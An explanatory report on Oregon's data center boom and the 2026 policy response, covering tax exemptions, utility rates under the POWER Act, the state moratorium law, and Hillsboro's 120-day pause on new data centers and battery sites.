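# The Oregon governor's support for local data center pauses, August 2026

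## Oregon's data centers and who decides whether one is built

In early August 2026 Tina Kotek, Oregon's Democratic governor, backed cities and counties that pause new data centers. She wanted a pause "until we can get this right", but she said that current law does not allow a statewide ban and she left that question to an advisory committee, Daily Tidings reported in *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses* (2026). No single office approves data centers in Oregon, which helps explain why the governor backed a pause but left other officials to impose it.

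### What a data center is and what it needs

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store, process and send digital information, and the power, cooling and network equipment that keeps them running. Bank records, cloud photo storage, web searches and streaming video all depend on data centers, according to *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry*, an assessment by the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026). The industry is decades older than the current boom in artificial intelligence, but AI has sharply raised demand for computing and the electricity it requires.

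The term "data center" covers buildings of very different sizes. Telecommunications companies run small ones where networks exchange traffic. "Retail" data centers rent space to several smaller customers, and "wholesale" ones lease large blocks of space and power to major tenants. Hyperscale data centers are the largest, and are usually run by or for a company such as Amazon, Google or Meta. In *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry*, a set of slides for the advisory committee, Wirkkala and Ferreira (2026) put the average computing load of a future hyperscale facility in Oregon at 47.6 megawatts, compared with 1.6 for a retail facility and 0.2 for a telecommunications one. A constant 47.6 megawatts would supply about 40,000 American homes.

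The first need is land. A state planning official told the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee in April that developers of the largest sites look for big, flat parcels with light industrial zoning, close to transmission lines and fiber-optic cable, according to *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 3* (2026), a facilitator's summary of the meeting. The amount of land varies by place. Morrow County, in the rural northeast, had approved 10 campuses on about 929 acres. Hillsboro, a suburb west of Portland, had 18 sites on about 430 acres, so its average site is roughly a quarter the size of Morrow County's average campus.

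Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.3, a facility uses 30 units of energy on cooling and other support for every 100 its computers use. A low PUE means little overhead, but the facility can still use an enormous amount of energy in total.

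The choice of cooling method also affects how much electricity and water a data center uses. Jeff Omelchuck, the retired head of the industry group Infrastructure Masons, described the trade-off at the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's first meeting, according to the committee's summary, *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 1* (2026). Evaporative towers use a lot of water but less electricity. Cooling with outside air uses little water, and liquid cooling, which is becoming more common, changes the trade-off again. An operator who saves water at the building may need more power, and the plant generating that power may also consume water.

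Data centers keep diesel generators on site for when the grid fails. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported in July that during storms and heat waves in other parts of the country, operators ran their generators nonstop for several days, even where local permits expressly prohibited it. It also reported that the Trump administration had used a 1930s emergency law five times in 2026 to let data centers leave the grid and burn diesel.

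### Where Oregon's data centers are and why companies came

Most of Oregon's data centers are in three areas. The western cluster is in Hillsboro and the rest of the Portland region. A second runs along the Columbia River from The Dalles, where Google has operated since 2006, to Morrow and Umatilla counties. The third is in the high desert of Central Oregon, around Prineville in Crook County, where Meta opened a data center in 2011. Wirkkala and colleagues found that Crook, Morrow, Umatilla and Washington counties, the last of which contains Hillsboro, hold about 81 percent of the state's operating facilities and more than 92 percent of their floor space.

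In OPB's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026), Terry Wirkkala, who directed the ECOnorthwest study, described eastern and western Oregon as essentially two separate markets. Eastern Oregon has 70 of the 111 operating facilities, including every operating hyperscale one. Western Oregon has the other 41, but it also has 23 of the 32 facilities planned or under construction, and nearly three quarters of the floor space in those 32. A pause in Hillsboro therefore affects much of what companies want to build next but almost none of the existing hyperscale capacity.

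News From The States gives the usual financial reasons for the boom: no sales tax, generous property tax incentives and relatively cheap electricity. The lack of a sales tax matters more to data center owners than to most businesses because they buy thousands of servers and replace them every few years. Omelchuck also cited hydropower, available land and fiber links, including undersea cables to Asia. Prineville's mayor, Jason Beebe, pointed to the incentives and the cool climate, which reduces cooling costs.

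Companies also tend to build where others have built, which Omelchuck called "data center gravity". For example, OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, began building in Morrow and Umatilla counties about 15 years ago, and that the area now has more than 50 facilities online. Local governments had economic reasons to approve data centers. Prineville's city manager told the committee that unemployment reached 20 percent after the timber mills closed and had fallen to around 6 percent since the data centers arrived, though this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the general recovery.

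### Why the counts disagree

Counts of Oregon's data centers reported in 2026 ranged from 123 to 144. VanderHart (2026), in *As Oregon cities buck data centers*, gave "roughly 125 facilities" in August. State planners had counted 123 buildings by 2025, up from 8 in 2000. Axios (2026) reported a Pew Research count of 142, of which 115 were operating and 27 were on the way. Wirkkala and Ferreira gave a total of 144 in the slides they showed the committee on July 31.

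Most of the gap comes from planned sites. The count of 144 excludes only decommissioned facilities, so it includes some that have not been built. The same slides list 111 operating facilities and 32 future ones, a total of 143, with no explanation for the difference of one. The finished September report has the same two figures. The best-documented number of data centers operating in mid-2026 is 111, although it comes from a commercial S&P Global database and the researchers did not independently verify all the information they used.

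Hillsboro officials refer to 18 data center sites, while VanderHart cites a website that lists 35 data centers in the city. Both numbers can be right, because a site may hold one building or several.

Oregon's rank among the states also depends on which data centers are counted. It is ninth in the Pew analysis, which covers data centers of every size and includes planned ones, but second for hyperscale sites alone. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led study (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), identified 403 such sites operating between May 2024 and April 2025, including 142 in Virginia, 56 in Oregon and 38 in Ohio. To qualify, a site had to serve a large cloud or content company, have electrical capacity in the tens of megawatts, and look like a hyperscale data center in satellite images and building-footprint data. Oregon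 also ranked second for the electricity these sites used, at about 11 terawatt-hours in the year, or some 13 percent of the sample's total.

The study reached the public mainly in November, when *Nature Sustainability* published it and OPB's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one US state* (2026) carried the ranking. Site counts and electricity use barely moved between the June preprint and the published version. The carbon estimate did: the preprint attributes 4.9 million metric tons of carbon dioxide to Oregon's sites, and OPB reports 1.3 million tons of greenhouse gases from the published study. The ranking is the sturdier result. (ECOnorthwest counts 67 operating hyperscale facilities in Oregon, not 56, but for a later date and with S&P's looser classification, which sets no size threshold.)

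### The approvals one project needs

A company that wants to build a data center first goes through land use review. Oregon sets 19 statewide planning goals, which cities and counties apply in their comprehensive plans before deciding on individual projects. Each city has an urban growth boundary, a line meant to keep development inside and farmland and forest outside. About 80 percent of the state's data centers are within these boundaries, and most of the rest are on rural industrial land.

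Local officials may have less room to refuse a data center on land already zoned for industry than residents expect. Tamra Mabbott, Morrow County's planning director, told the committee that her county judges such applications against set standards and generally approves those that meet them. Hillsboro also permits data centers in its industrial areas, with some limitations, according to *Data Centers and Hillsboro* (Dias, 2026). A moratorium appeals to city councils largely because, without one, planners have to process applications under the existing code. State law sets conditions for adopting a moratorium.

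Local and state officials get more say when the land has the wrong zoning. A city can't move its growth boundary unless the state acknowledges the change. A landowner who wants to turn farmland into industrial land must justify an exception to the statewide goal that protects farms. Morrow County went through that process to rezone 1,260 acres for an unusually large data center. More of these requests may follow. In April the state's planning department had inquiries about more than 9,000 acres of new data center development, and about 6,500 of those acres would need a boundary expansion or a rural rezoning.

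A data center also needs electricity, which Omelchuck said is usually the first constraint to limit a project. The local utility arranges the connection, and who sets the rates depends on who owns the utility. The Oregon Public Utility Commission sets them for the three investor-owned companies, Portland General Electric, Pacific Power and Idaho Power. Cooperatives and other consumer-owned utilities set their own through local boards. The POWER Act, a 2025 law that allows very large users to be put in a separate class with separate rates, covers only the three investor-owned companies, as commission staff explained in the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5* (2026). It does not cover Umatilla Electric Cooperative, which serves parts of Umatilla and Morrow counties. The cooperative's president told the committee that its own rules already make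 data centers pay the cost of the power they need.

The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) issues air and water pollution permits under state and federal law. A data center may need an air permit for its diesel generators, for example, or a water permit to discharge cooling water. For years these permits drew little attention compared with zoning and taxes. In October 2026, Kotek told DEQ to stop approving them for data centers until the following July. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) described the order as equivalent to a statewide moratorium.

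Data centers mostly get their cooling water from city systems, so the city often decides on water supply as well as zoning. A company that wants to pump its own water from a river or aquifer generally needs a water right from the Oregon Water Resources Department. Cities and companies can also negotiate over supply. Prineville, for example, worked with its data center companies on a system that stores water underground for later use.

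Some projects also need to use or buy state land. *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027* (Porter, 2026) lists easements, rights-of-way, leases, land-use permits and sales among the ways they can do this. In late July, Kotek cancelled a sale of state land for a proposed 75-acre data center in Salem, the capital. VanderHart noted that the project might still go ahead, since it also relied on other land. A company that builds entirely on private land and doesn't need to cross state property would not need the state to grant any of these.

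### How the tax exemptions work

Companies don't need a tax exemption to build a data center, but they weigh it heavily when they choose a site. Property tax in Oregon pays for counties, cities, schools and local services such as fire districts. A data center would ordinarily owe this tax on its land, building and equipment, and much of the value is in the equipment.

An enterprise zone is an area, sponsored by local governments, where state law temporarily exempts qualifying new business investment from property tax. The standard exemption lasts three to five years, and some rural zones offer up to 15. The company has to meet conditions, usually including new jobs, and its land stays taxable. When the exemption ends, the building and equipment are taxed at their current value. Because computers lose value quickly, the tax on the original servers would have been highest during the exempt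 years.

The Strategic Investment Program gives very large projects a partial tax exemption for 15 years. The company pays tax on the first part of its investment and is exempt on the rest. If the first $100 million of a $1 billion project were taxed, the other $900 million would be exempt. In return, the company pays the community a fee equal to part of its tax savings, along with anything else local officials negotiate. The county must agree before the state grants the exemption, and so must the city if the site is inside city limits.

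So local governments choose whether to offer the deal, but the Legislature sets its terms and can change them. It did so in March 2026, when it passed a one-year pause on a popular incentive for data centers, according to OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026).

### What each level of government can stop

A city council can halt data center applications only within city limits, and the counties with the most hyperscale sites have shown little interest in halting them. The chair of Umatilla County's commission sits on Kotek's seven-member advisory committee, according to the State of Oregon's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee* page. After the October order, the county sued to restart permitting.

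The governor can withhold state land and give instructions to state agencies, though the Umatilla lawsuit is about how far those instructions can go. She cannot repeal a tax exemption or make a county deny a zoning application that meets its code. The Legislature can change the tax exemptions, the planning laws and the rules for utilities, and it could enact a statewide moratorium on private land if it had the votes. Its next regular session begins in January 2027, five months after Kotek backed local pauses and two months after she was up for reelection.

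## January to early July 2026: a committee, a tax bill and higher power rates

Kotek convened the Data Center Advisory Committee on January 20, 2026, about six months before she backed local pauses. She gave its seven members until October to recommend policies to her and the Legislature. Baumhardt, in *Oregon governor forms new committee to advise on massive data center growth*, called the committee the state's first big foray into data center policy, after several 2025 laws meant to curb electricity rates.

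### The advisory committee

Electricity bills were the immediate worry. Baumhardt reported that residential rates at Oregon's investor-owned utilities had risen by an average of 50 percent in five years. Large industrial users, including data centers, paid much less per kilowatt-hour. *Oregon Gov. Kotek to create statewide data center advisory committee* (Samayoa, 2026) cited figures from the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a nonprofit that represents residential customers. At Portland General Electric (PGE), the state's largest utility, large industrial users paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and households paid close to 20 cents. Some gap is normal, because large users take power in bulk and need less of the local network of poles and wires.

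In her charge to the committee, Kotek asked for advice on managing data center growth. She wanted to know how to steer data centers to places where they would create jobs and raise long-term revenue for rural communities, how to supply them with reliable power without burdening other customers, and how to protect water that farms and other industries need. She also asked members to consider the state's climate goals and name any other issues that a state policy should cover. She did not ask whether Oregon should stop building data centers, but the charge was broad enough to allow that question later. At the first meeting, on February 27, Kotek's climate adviser, Amy Schlusser, said that the charge should not arbitrarily constrain the members, according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's summary.

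Most of the members came from energy or climate policy. The co-chairs were Margaret Hoffmann, who sits on the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional energy planning body, and Michael Jung, who directs a climate center at the consultancy ICF. Kotek also appointed Greg Dotson, who teaches energy and environmental law at the University of Oregon, and Bill Edmonds, a former utility executive. Tim Miller runs the nonprofit Oregon Business for Climate, and Jean Wilson is a renewable energy executive. Dan Dorran, who chairs the Umatilla County Commission, was the only local elected official. No one on the committee was from a data center company or a construction union.

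The committee planned six monthly public meetings, starting with economic development and the workforce, then water, land use, and energy. It set aside June for other issues and July 31 for public comment and its recommendations. Slides from the State of Oregon also listed a review of other states' rules and a fact-finding study of what drives data center development in Oregon. Members called the format "Data Center University", and for the first few months they mostly listened. The idea of a pause came up as early as the February meeting, where Robert Camarillo, who represents Oregon's construction unions, said he opposed any moratorium because regular upgrades and rebuilds can mean steady work where data centers cluster.

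Schlusser also told the members that Kotek had added tax policy to their list. That same week, Kotek was refusing to exclude data centers from her own tax bill.

### The tax bill

In December 2025, the week she announced her reelection bid, Kotek promised to move Oregon up the national rankings of business-friendly states. Her main proposal for the short 2026 session, House Bill 4084, would speed up state permits for large projects in favored industries and lengthen the property tax exemptions that companies get for investing in enterprise zones. Standard exemptions ran for up to five years. An early version of the bill would have let local governments add as many as 10 years after the third year, according to a legislative staff analysis. By March, lawmakers had cut the proposed limit to 10 years in total, as the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for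 data centers* (2026) reported.

The bill did not single out data centers, but they stood to gain the most from it because they cost so much to build and equip. KLCC's *Data centers are cut — for now — from a bill* (2026) cited figures from The Oregonian showing that data centers saved more than $45 million through standard enterprise zones in 2025 and $85 million in 2026. Tax Fairness Oregon, an advocacy group, put their savings from all Oregon tax breaks at more than $457 million a year, up from $330 million a year earlier.

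Sen. Jeff Golden, a Democrat from Ashland, wanted to bar data centers and cryptocurrency mines from the tax breaks. He co-chaired the budget subcommittee that was due to hear the bill. After he said he would propose the change, the bill moved from his agenda to a different budget committee. Golden complained publicly that he had taken the matter "all the way to the top of the food chain", and later described his idea to News From The States as "a mild proposal that was treated as radical". Kotek said in the last week of February that she would not support such safeguards.

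Kotek's refusal lasted about a week. Over the following weekend Rep. Nancy Nathanson, a Eugene Democrat, proposed a temporary exclusion, and on Monday, March 2, a budget subcommittee approved it. Kotek's office said the same day that she supported it because it would "address immediate concerns" and allow time to develop further policies. Some rural Republicans objected. Sen. Mike McLane, whose district includes data centers in Crook County, said the centers had created hundreds of long-term jobs there and that local governments should decide which projects deserve a tax break. He complained that people east of the mountains kept bearing the consequences of disputes in the Willamette Valley, the populous western part of the state.

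The House passed the bill on March 4 and the Senate on March 6, and it became law on March 31, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 4084* (2026). The exclusion will probably last longer than a year, although it is often called a one-year pause. It runs until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends, which could be fall 2027 or later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026).

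The law halted only a subsidy and did not stop construction. Data centers that already have exemptions keep them, including those still in planning or construction. New ones can still use the Strategic Investment Program if they are large enough. Philomath News describes the measure as a pause on the standard enterprise zone program, which would leave the longer rural exemptions available too.

### The rush to apply

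The bill took effect on June 5, 91 days after the session ended. Companies had three months' notice, and eight of them used it in Hillsboro to sign 17 applications for enterprise zone exemptions between late March and May 1. The dates below come from the lawsuit that followed, 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Petition for Writ of Review and Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

| Company | Applications | Signed | Years of exemption |
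|---|---|---|---|
| SI POR03E and POR03F | 2 | March 27 | 2030–35 and 2031–36 |
| Flexential | 1 | April 8 | 2033–37 |
| Nvidia | 1 | April 21 | 2027–31 |
| Adobe | 1 | April 22 | 2026–32 |
| NTT Global Data Centers | 6 | April 24 | Six periods, from 2036–41 to 2046–51 |
| QTS | 2 | April 28 | 2031–36, possibly others |
| Dropbox | 1 | April 28 | 2029–33 |
| CoreWeave | 3 | May 1 | 2030–36 (two) and 2031–37 |

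The city signed contracts with Adobe and CoreWeave on about the day each company signed its application, and with NTT three days later. The plaintiffs believe that Hillsboro gave written approval to all 17 on about May 27 and that Washington County followed on about June 4, the day before the pause began. Many of the applications seem to cover upgrades to existing data centers. Bartholomew (2026), in *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court*, identified three sites that could get new ones: farmland on Jackson School Road, farmland on Evergreen Road and a closed corporate park on Aloclek Drive.

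### The lawsuit over the exemptions

1000 Friends of Oregon, a nonprofit that defends the state's land use system, sued Hillsboro and Washington County on June 22. Its 11 co-plaintiffs include a Hillsboro city councilor, a Beaverton school board member, the state's largest teachers' union and a farmer whose land is surrounded by data centers. The union joined mainly over the cost to school funding statewide. The petition cites an estimate from The Oregonian that Hillsboro's data centers are getting $84 million in tax breaks this year, or nearly $300,000 per job.

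The plaintiffs asked the county's circuit court for a writ of review, a procedure in which a judge checks whether local officials stayed within their powers and followed the rules. They want the judge to annul the contracts and approvals.

The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that city staff had no authority to promise tax breaks from a program that will have expired. Hillsboro's council renewed its enterprise zone in 2017 for 10 years, and under state law all existing zones end by June 30, 2032. NTT's first exemption would not start until 2036. The plaintiffs make the same argument against all eight companies, but it looks much weaker against Adobe, whose exemption would start in 2026, while the zone still exists.

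The argument about public notice could matter more because it doesn't depend on when an exemption starts. The plaintiffs say state law required Hillsboro to post the full terms on its website for 21 days, and the city never did. They say the city can't fix the mistake now because the pause bars new approvals. They also say the city and county lacked enough evidence to make the findings the law requires. For some applicants, these include a finding that the project would significantly help the local economy and increase employment.

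City officials did not respond to Bartholomew's questions about the suit. They said earlier that they can't deny an application that meets state law and the council's policies. A county spokesperson said the county had reviewed the applications "consistent with the law".

The case appears to be undecided. The plaintiffs' docket page, *Our impact* by 1000 Friends of Oregon, lists the petition as filed and shows no ruling. The page is undated, but its other entries place it between late June and late October 2026.

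### The Hillsboro primary

Anger in Hillsboro was already affecting elections by the time the case reached court. Residents and farmers had spent the winter fighting Senate Bill 1586, which would have brought 373 acres of rural land inside the city's growth boundary for high-tech industry. The bill died in March (Figueroa, 2026, *Hillsboro will not get more industrial land for high tech, data centers*). In May, The Oregonian revealed the new tax exemptions, some of which extend decades into the future.

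That month Hillsboro voters ousted a long-serving state senator whom opponents had portrayed as too friendly to data centers. VanderHart (2026), in *Oregon governor says state is a ‘cheap date’ for data centers*, called the debate over data centers "the defining factor" in the race. Several people and groups behind the June lawsuit, including the teachers' union, had campaigned against data centers that spring. Brannan (2026), in *How revelations like $450M tax breaks created a powerful opposition movement*, credited the wider movement with a key role in the success of a new group of candidates who oppose data centers.

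These are reporters' judgments, and one primary in the city with the most planned development is weak evidence about voters in Prineville or Umatilla. But Kotek would be on the ballot in November, and VanderHart wrote that she "hasn't been immune to the pressure".

### How the POWER Act assigns costs

On electricity, Kotek could already point to the POWER Act, which puts data centers and other customers that use more than 20 megawatts in a separate rate class. The separate class follows an old principle in utility regulation, that each group of customers should pay the costs it causes. If a utility builds power lines mainly for data centers and spreads the bill over everyone, households help pay for growth they did little to cause.

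The Oregon Public Utility Commission applied the act to PGE first. On May 7 it issued *Order No. 26-154* (2026), which created a data center class called Schedule 96. The most important change is in how PGE divides the cost of new infrastructure. Utility Dive reports that the order assigns more of the shared cost to the customer classes whose demand is growing fastest, and does so indefinitely instead of for 10 years.

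Suppose a utility spends $100 million on new transmission lines, and data centers account for 20 percent of all demand but 80 percent of the recent growth. Data centers would pay $20 million if the utility split the cost by share of total demand, and $80 million if it split the cost by share of growth. PGE's formula is more complicated, but it also shifts costs toward data centers.

The order also deals with the risk that a data center leaves, or uses less power than it asked for, after PGE has built the equipment to serve it. Data centers must pay for most of the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. Commission staff told the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee in June that the larger ones must sign longer contracts and owe exit fees if they leave early.

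A new data center may also have to wait for clean power, because PGE can't connect it until there is enough to serve it under Oregon's clean electricity law. A company can move ahead in the queue by signing a contract for a specific renewable project and paying for all of it, according to slides by the commission's Moser and Stevens (2026).

Customers with 100 megawatts or more of capacity also pay a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure to Protect Customers* (2026). A data center that drew 100 megawatts around the clock would owe almost $8.8 million a year. The surcharge funds programs that offset costs for residential customers, including low-income households.

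### What the new rates did to bills

PGE had hoped to start charging the new rates on June 10, but the commission took another month to check them. The Citizens' Utility Board supported the delay. It had earlier complained that PGE's proposal would still overcharge households, as OPB's *Oregon utility regulators delay PGE’s data center rate increase for a month* (2026) reported. The commissioners unanimously approved the rates on July 7, effective the next day.

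The May order set up the new class, and PGE filed the rates in June. The best source for the final percentages is therefore the commission's July announcement, Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* (2026), which gives an average increase of 29 percent for data centers and an average decrease of 1.3 percent for households. Samayoa (2026), in *Oregon approves PGE’s 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law*, gives the same figure for households but 29.7 percent for data centers. A PGE spokesman said corrections during the delay had raised data center rates a little, which may explain the difference. Samayoa also lists large industrial users among those paying more, but the commission says that industrial customers other than data centers got a 1.4 percent cut.

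The decrease saves a typical household $1.91 a month. PGE's residential bills had risen by about $7.97 a month on April 1, according to KYKN's *Oregon PUC Approves April 1 Electric Rate Increases for PGE and PacifiCorp* (2026), so the July cut reversed about a quarter of that increase. The savings may not last long, because on July 31 PGE asked to raise household rates by another 3.9 percent, or $8.33 a month, in the summer of 2027, according to Samayoa's *Portland General Electric proposes to raise residential rates by nearly 4%* (2026). Bob Jenks, who runs the Citizens' Utility Board, had told the advisory committee in June not to expect data centers to lower anyone's bill, though he thought good rules might slow the increases.

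The July rates apply only to PGE's customers. The Oregon Public Utility Commission later approved a separate settlement for Pacific Power.

### The "cheap date" remark

On July 2, five days before the commission voted, Kotek held a press event to promote the PGE rates. She said Oregon needed to "stop being a cheap date" for data centers. When reporters asked what would change, she said she would wait for the advisory committee but expected "some very specific actions". She mentioned water and energy, and asked whether communities were getting the best deal when tax policy changes to encourage growth. Nora Apter of the environmental group Climate Solutions appeared with her and wanted the governor and lawmakers to pass a comprehensive statewide strategy in 2027.

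Oregon's two U.S. senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, wrote to the committee the same day. Their letter, released by Senator Wyden's office (2026), passed on constituents' worries about power bills, water, noise, farmland, tribal rights and secrecy. It also mentioned reports that steam from a data center had disrupted flights in The Dalles. But the senators praised the industry's union jobs too, and they asked the committee to strike a balance, not to impose a moratorium.

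Some other states were discussing bans on new data centers by then, but VanderHart wrote that Kotek gave no sign of wanting one in Oregon.

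## Hillsboro, Salem and the other places that considered a pause

On July 27, less than four weeks after Kotek's "cheap date" remark, Hillsboro stopped accepting applications for new data centers. Salem's council began work on its own pause within about two weeks, and Woodburn, a smaller city between Salem and Portland, passed one in September. A 1980 state law restricts when an Oregon city or county may adopt a moratorium, specifies what it has to show, and limits how long the pause may last.

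### The moratorium law

The law applies to any moratorium on construction or land development. Lawmakers treated moratoriums as a statewide concern because a pause in one city can disrupt its neighbors' housing and economic plans. But the current text, sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute Chapter 197* (2025), also states that limited moratoriums "may be both necessary and desirable".

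Before adopting a pause, a city or county must notify the state planning department in writing at least 45 days ahead of the final public hearing. It must also write findings that justify the pause and hold a hearing on them.

The findings must rest on one of two grounds. One is a shortage of public facilities, such as water or sewer service, that would otherwise occur during the pause. The city must show how far new development would exceed its capacity and limit the pause to the areas that would run short. If it rations the remaining capacity, it must accommodate housing and business as much as possible.

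The other ground, "compelling need", has more requirements. On urban land, the city must find that its existing rules can't prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development, that the alternatives to a pause are unsatisfactory, and that the harm outweighs the effects on neighboring governments. The pause can't unreasonably restrict the supply of housing or commercial and industrial buildings. The city must also have the resources to finish writing new rules before the pause ends.

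The ground a city chooses determines how long it can wait:

| Ground | First period | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of public facilities | Up to six months after the city adopts a plan to fix the shortage, which it must do within 60 days | Up to three, of six months each |
| Compelling need, urban land | 120 days | Up to six months each, with no stated limit on the number |
| Compelling need, rural land | No stated limit, but the county needs a work plan and schedule | None mentioned |

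To extend a pause, the council has to hold another hearing, give the state 14 days' notice, and find that the problem still exists and that the council is making reasonable progress on it. Public.Law's *ORS 197.520* cites a 2008 Oregon Court of Appeals decision, in a case between a hotel company and Portland, that a city can't amend a moratorium without repeating the adoption procedure.

Anyone who wants to overturn a moratorium must go to the Land Use Board of Appeals, a state tribunal. The circuit courts, where 1000 Friends of Oregon challenged Hillsboro's tax exemptions, cannot review moratoriums. The board accepts a city's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, but it must invalidate a moratorium that violates the statute.

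Exemptions can also cause problems. According to state summaries of the board's rulings, the board decided in 2007 that Portland's exemptions for several types of property amounted to a program for rationing the remaining capacity. Portland also had to explain why it had rejected a property owner's proposed change to one exemption.

An appeal may still be decided too late to help a developer. The coastal city of Bandon adopted a 35-day moratorium on December 5, 1989, and landowners appealed. The board reversed the moratorium on July 13, 1990 (Holstun, 1990), six months after it had expired, and by then Bandon had adopted three more.

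### Why companies hurry to file

Oregon cities and counties judge a land use application by the standards in force when a company first submitted it. Planners call this the goalpost rule, and it appears in ORS 227.178 for cities and ORS 215.427 for counties. If the application is incomplete, the company generally has 180 days to supply what is missing and keep its original filing date.

The rule protects people who spend money on a design that meets the code. It also encourages companies to file quickly, because a company can keep the standards in force when it applied even if the council bans data centers the next day. In the spring, eight companies responded to a similar incentive by applying for Hillsboro tax exemptions before the state's cutoff.

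The 45-day notice gives landowners and neighboring governments time to object, but it also gives developers time to submit applications for the projects a city wants to stop. Hillsboro and Salem both ran into this problem in the same week of July.

### Hillsboro's 120-day pause

Hillsboro's council had been considering a pause since April, when it asked staff for a work session on the options, according to the City of Hillsboro. More than 200 people packed a council meeting on June 2, many of them angry about data centers' tax exemptions (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro residents push back on ‘data center explosion’*). The city valued the property of data centers and their tenants at about $11 billion, of which about $7.2 billion was exempt from property tax in 2025.

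Some residents wanted the council to reject individual projects, but city staff decide data center applications in most of Hillsboro's industrial zones, after a public notice and subject to appeal. The city's code had no category for data centers and grouped them with other "industrial services". At a work session a week later, councilors asked staff to look into a separate category and additional development standards, according to the City of Hillsboro's *June 9 Special Work Session on Data Centers* (2026).

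Land was another concern. In April, Dan Dias, the city's economic and community development director, told the governor's Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee that Hillsboro has little industrial land left and that data centers compete with other industries for it, according to the committee. His slides listed rising land prices as a recent trend.

Hillsboro's council adopted the pause unanimously at a special meeting on the morning of Monday, July 27. Mayor Beach Pace said the city had given only a day's notice so that technology companies couldn't rush in applications first (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*). Most people who testified supported the pause. The Washington County Chamber of Commerce, the Westside Economic Alliance and three unions, including ones for electricians and carpenters, opposed it. The chamber wanted the council to consult more and let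 the governor's committee finish its work first.

The pause covers new and expanded data centers and battery storage sites, but only where they are a "primary use". The City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) defines this as a use that accounts for more than 20 percent of a site's floor space, original construction value or electrical capacity, or for more than 20 megawatts of that capacity. A factory with a 50-megawatt supply could still add a server room that used up to 10 megawatts, if the room also stayed within the limits for space and value.

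The most disputed part of the pause was its inclusion of batteries. Portland General Electric and renewable energy advocates asked the council to leave them out, arguing that storage makes the grid more reliable. Councilors Cristian Salgado and Rob Harris agreed that batteries are different from data centers but said the city needed to understand the effects of both.

Existing data centers can keep operating, and projects with land use applications already on file can go ahead. OPB's *Hillsboro mayor’s absence looms large in heated data center discussions* (2026) reported that Data Center Maps, a website that lists individual facilities, showed 34 data centers in Hillsboro in June. The website showed 35 by the time of the vote. The city's July figures, in Daily Tidings' *Hillsboro Pauses New Data Centers for 120 Days*, show 21 sites on 470 acres, with 16 already built. That leaves five under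 construction or seeking permits, though Bartholomew reported at least seven.

The pause could still apply to some of the companies that won tax exemptions in the spring. Their 17 applications covered 11 sites, four of them vacant, according to the city. A tax exemption is not a land use approval, so a company with a vacant site and no land use application on file by July 27 would have to wait.

### Was one day's notice enough?

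Pace defended giving the public 24 hours' notice of a meeting. The 45-day notice is a separate requirement and goes to the state planning department. Hillsboro could have met both requirements if it had written to the department by June 12, three days after the June work session, and said little about it in public. The city's announcement of the pause doesn't mention such a letter.

If Hillsboro never sent the notice, an opponent would have had a strong argument, because the statute bars a city from adopting a moratorium "unless it first" gives notice. The moratorium section has no emergency exception like the one in state law that lets cities give late notice of ordinary zoning changes.

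Hillsboro's city attorney, Chad Jacobs, advised councilors that state law limited a moratorium to 120 days, which suggests that the city relied on compelling need as its legal basis. That would have required the city to find that its existing rules couldn't prevent irrevocable public harm. But the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* says that the city's findings "do not conclude" that data centers or battery sites are harmful to its environment or economy, and that they identify enough questions and concerns to justify taking time for study.

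Hillsboro's legal position looks weakest on the question of harm. "Irrevocable public harm" sounds like a higher bar than a list of open questions, even if, as a lawyer for the city could fairly argue, the statute is about preventing harm and Hillsboro didn't need to show that any had happened yet. The city made a stronger case that it had the resources to write new rules, since it reassigned staff to the work and warned that housing projects might move more slowly as a result.

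Appeals to the board are normally due within 21 days of a decision, which in this case meant mid-August. The pause was still in force in mid-November, so no appeal had overturned it by then.

### What Hillsboro did with the time

The city had 120 days, until November 24. It planned to release draft zoning rules on August 11, hold a planning commission work session on August 12 and a public hearing on August 26, and bring the rules to the council in September and October. These rules would define data centers, set where they can go and require companies to confirm that utility service was available before applying. A second set of rules, on matters such as building height, buffers and green construction, would follow in winter and spring 2027, along with changes to the city's tax incentive policies.

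The City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* gives a legal reason for the split. The city wanted to finish local studies before writing the design standards so that the standards could survive a court challenge.

The council unanimously approved the first set of rules in October, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). The article's chronology is muddled, since it places the July moratorium after the October vote, but an October approval fits the city's schedule.

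The October rules didn't remove the case for a longer pause. If the moratorium ended on November 24, a company could apply the next day and, under the goalpost rule, avoid the design standards due in 2027. The council scheduled a vote for November 17 on extending the pause by up to six months, to late May. (Bartholomew had reported in July that an extension would last 120 days, but the statute and the city both give six months.)

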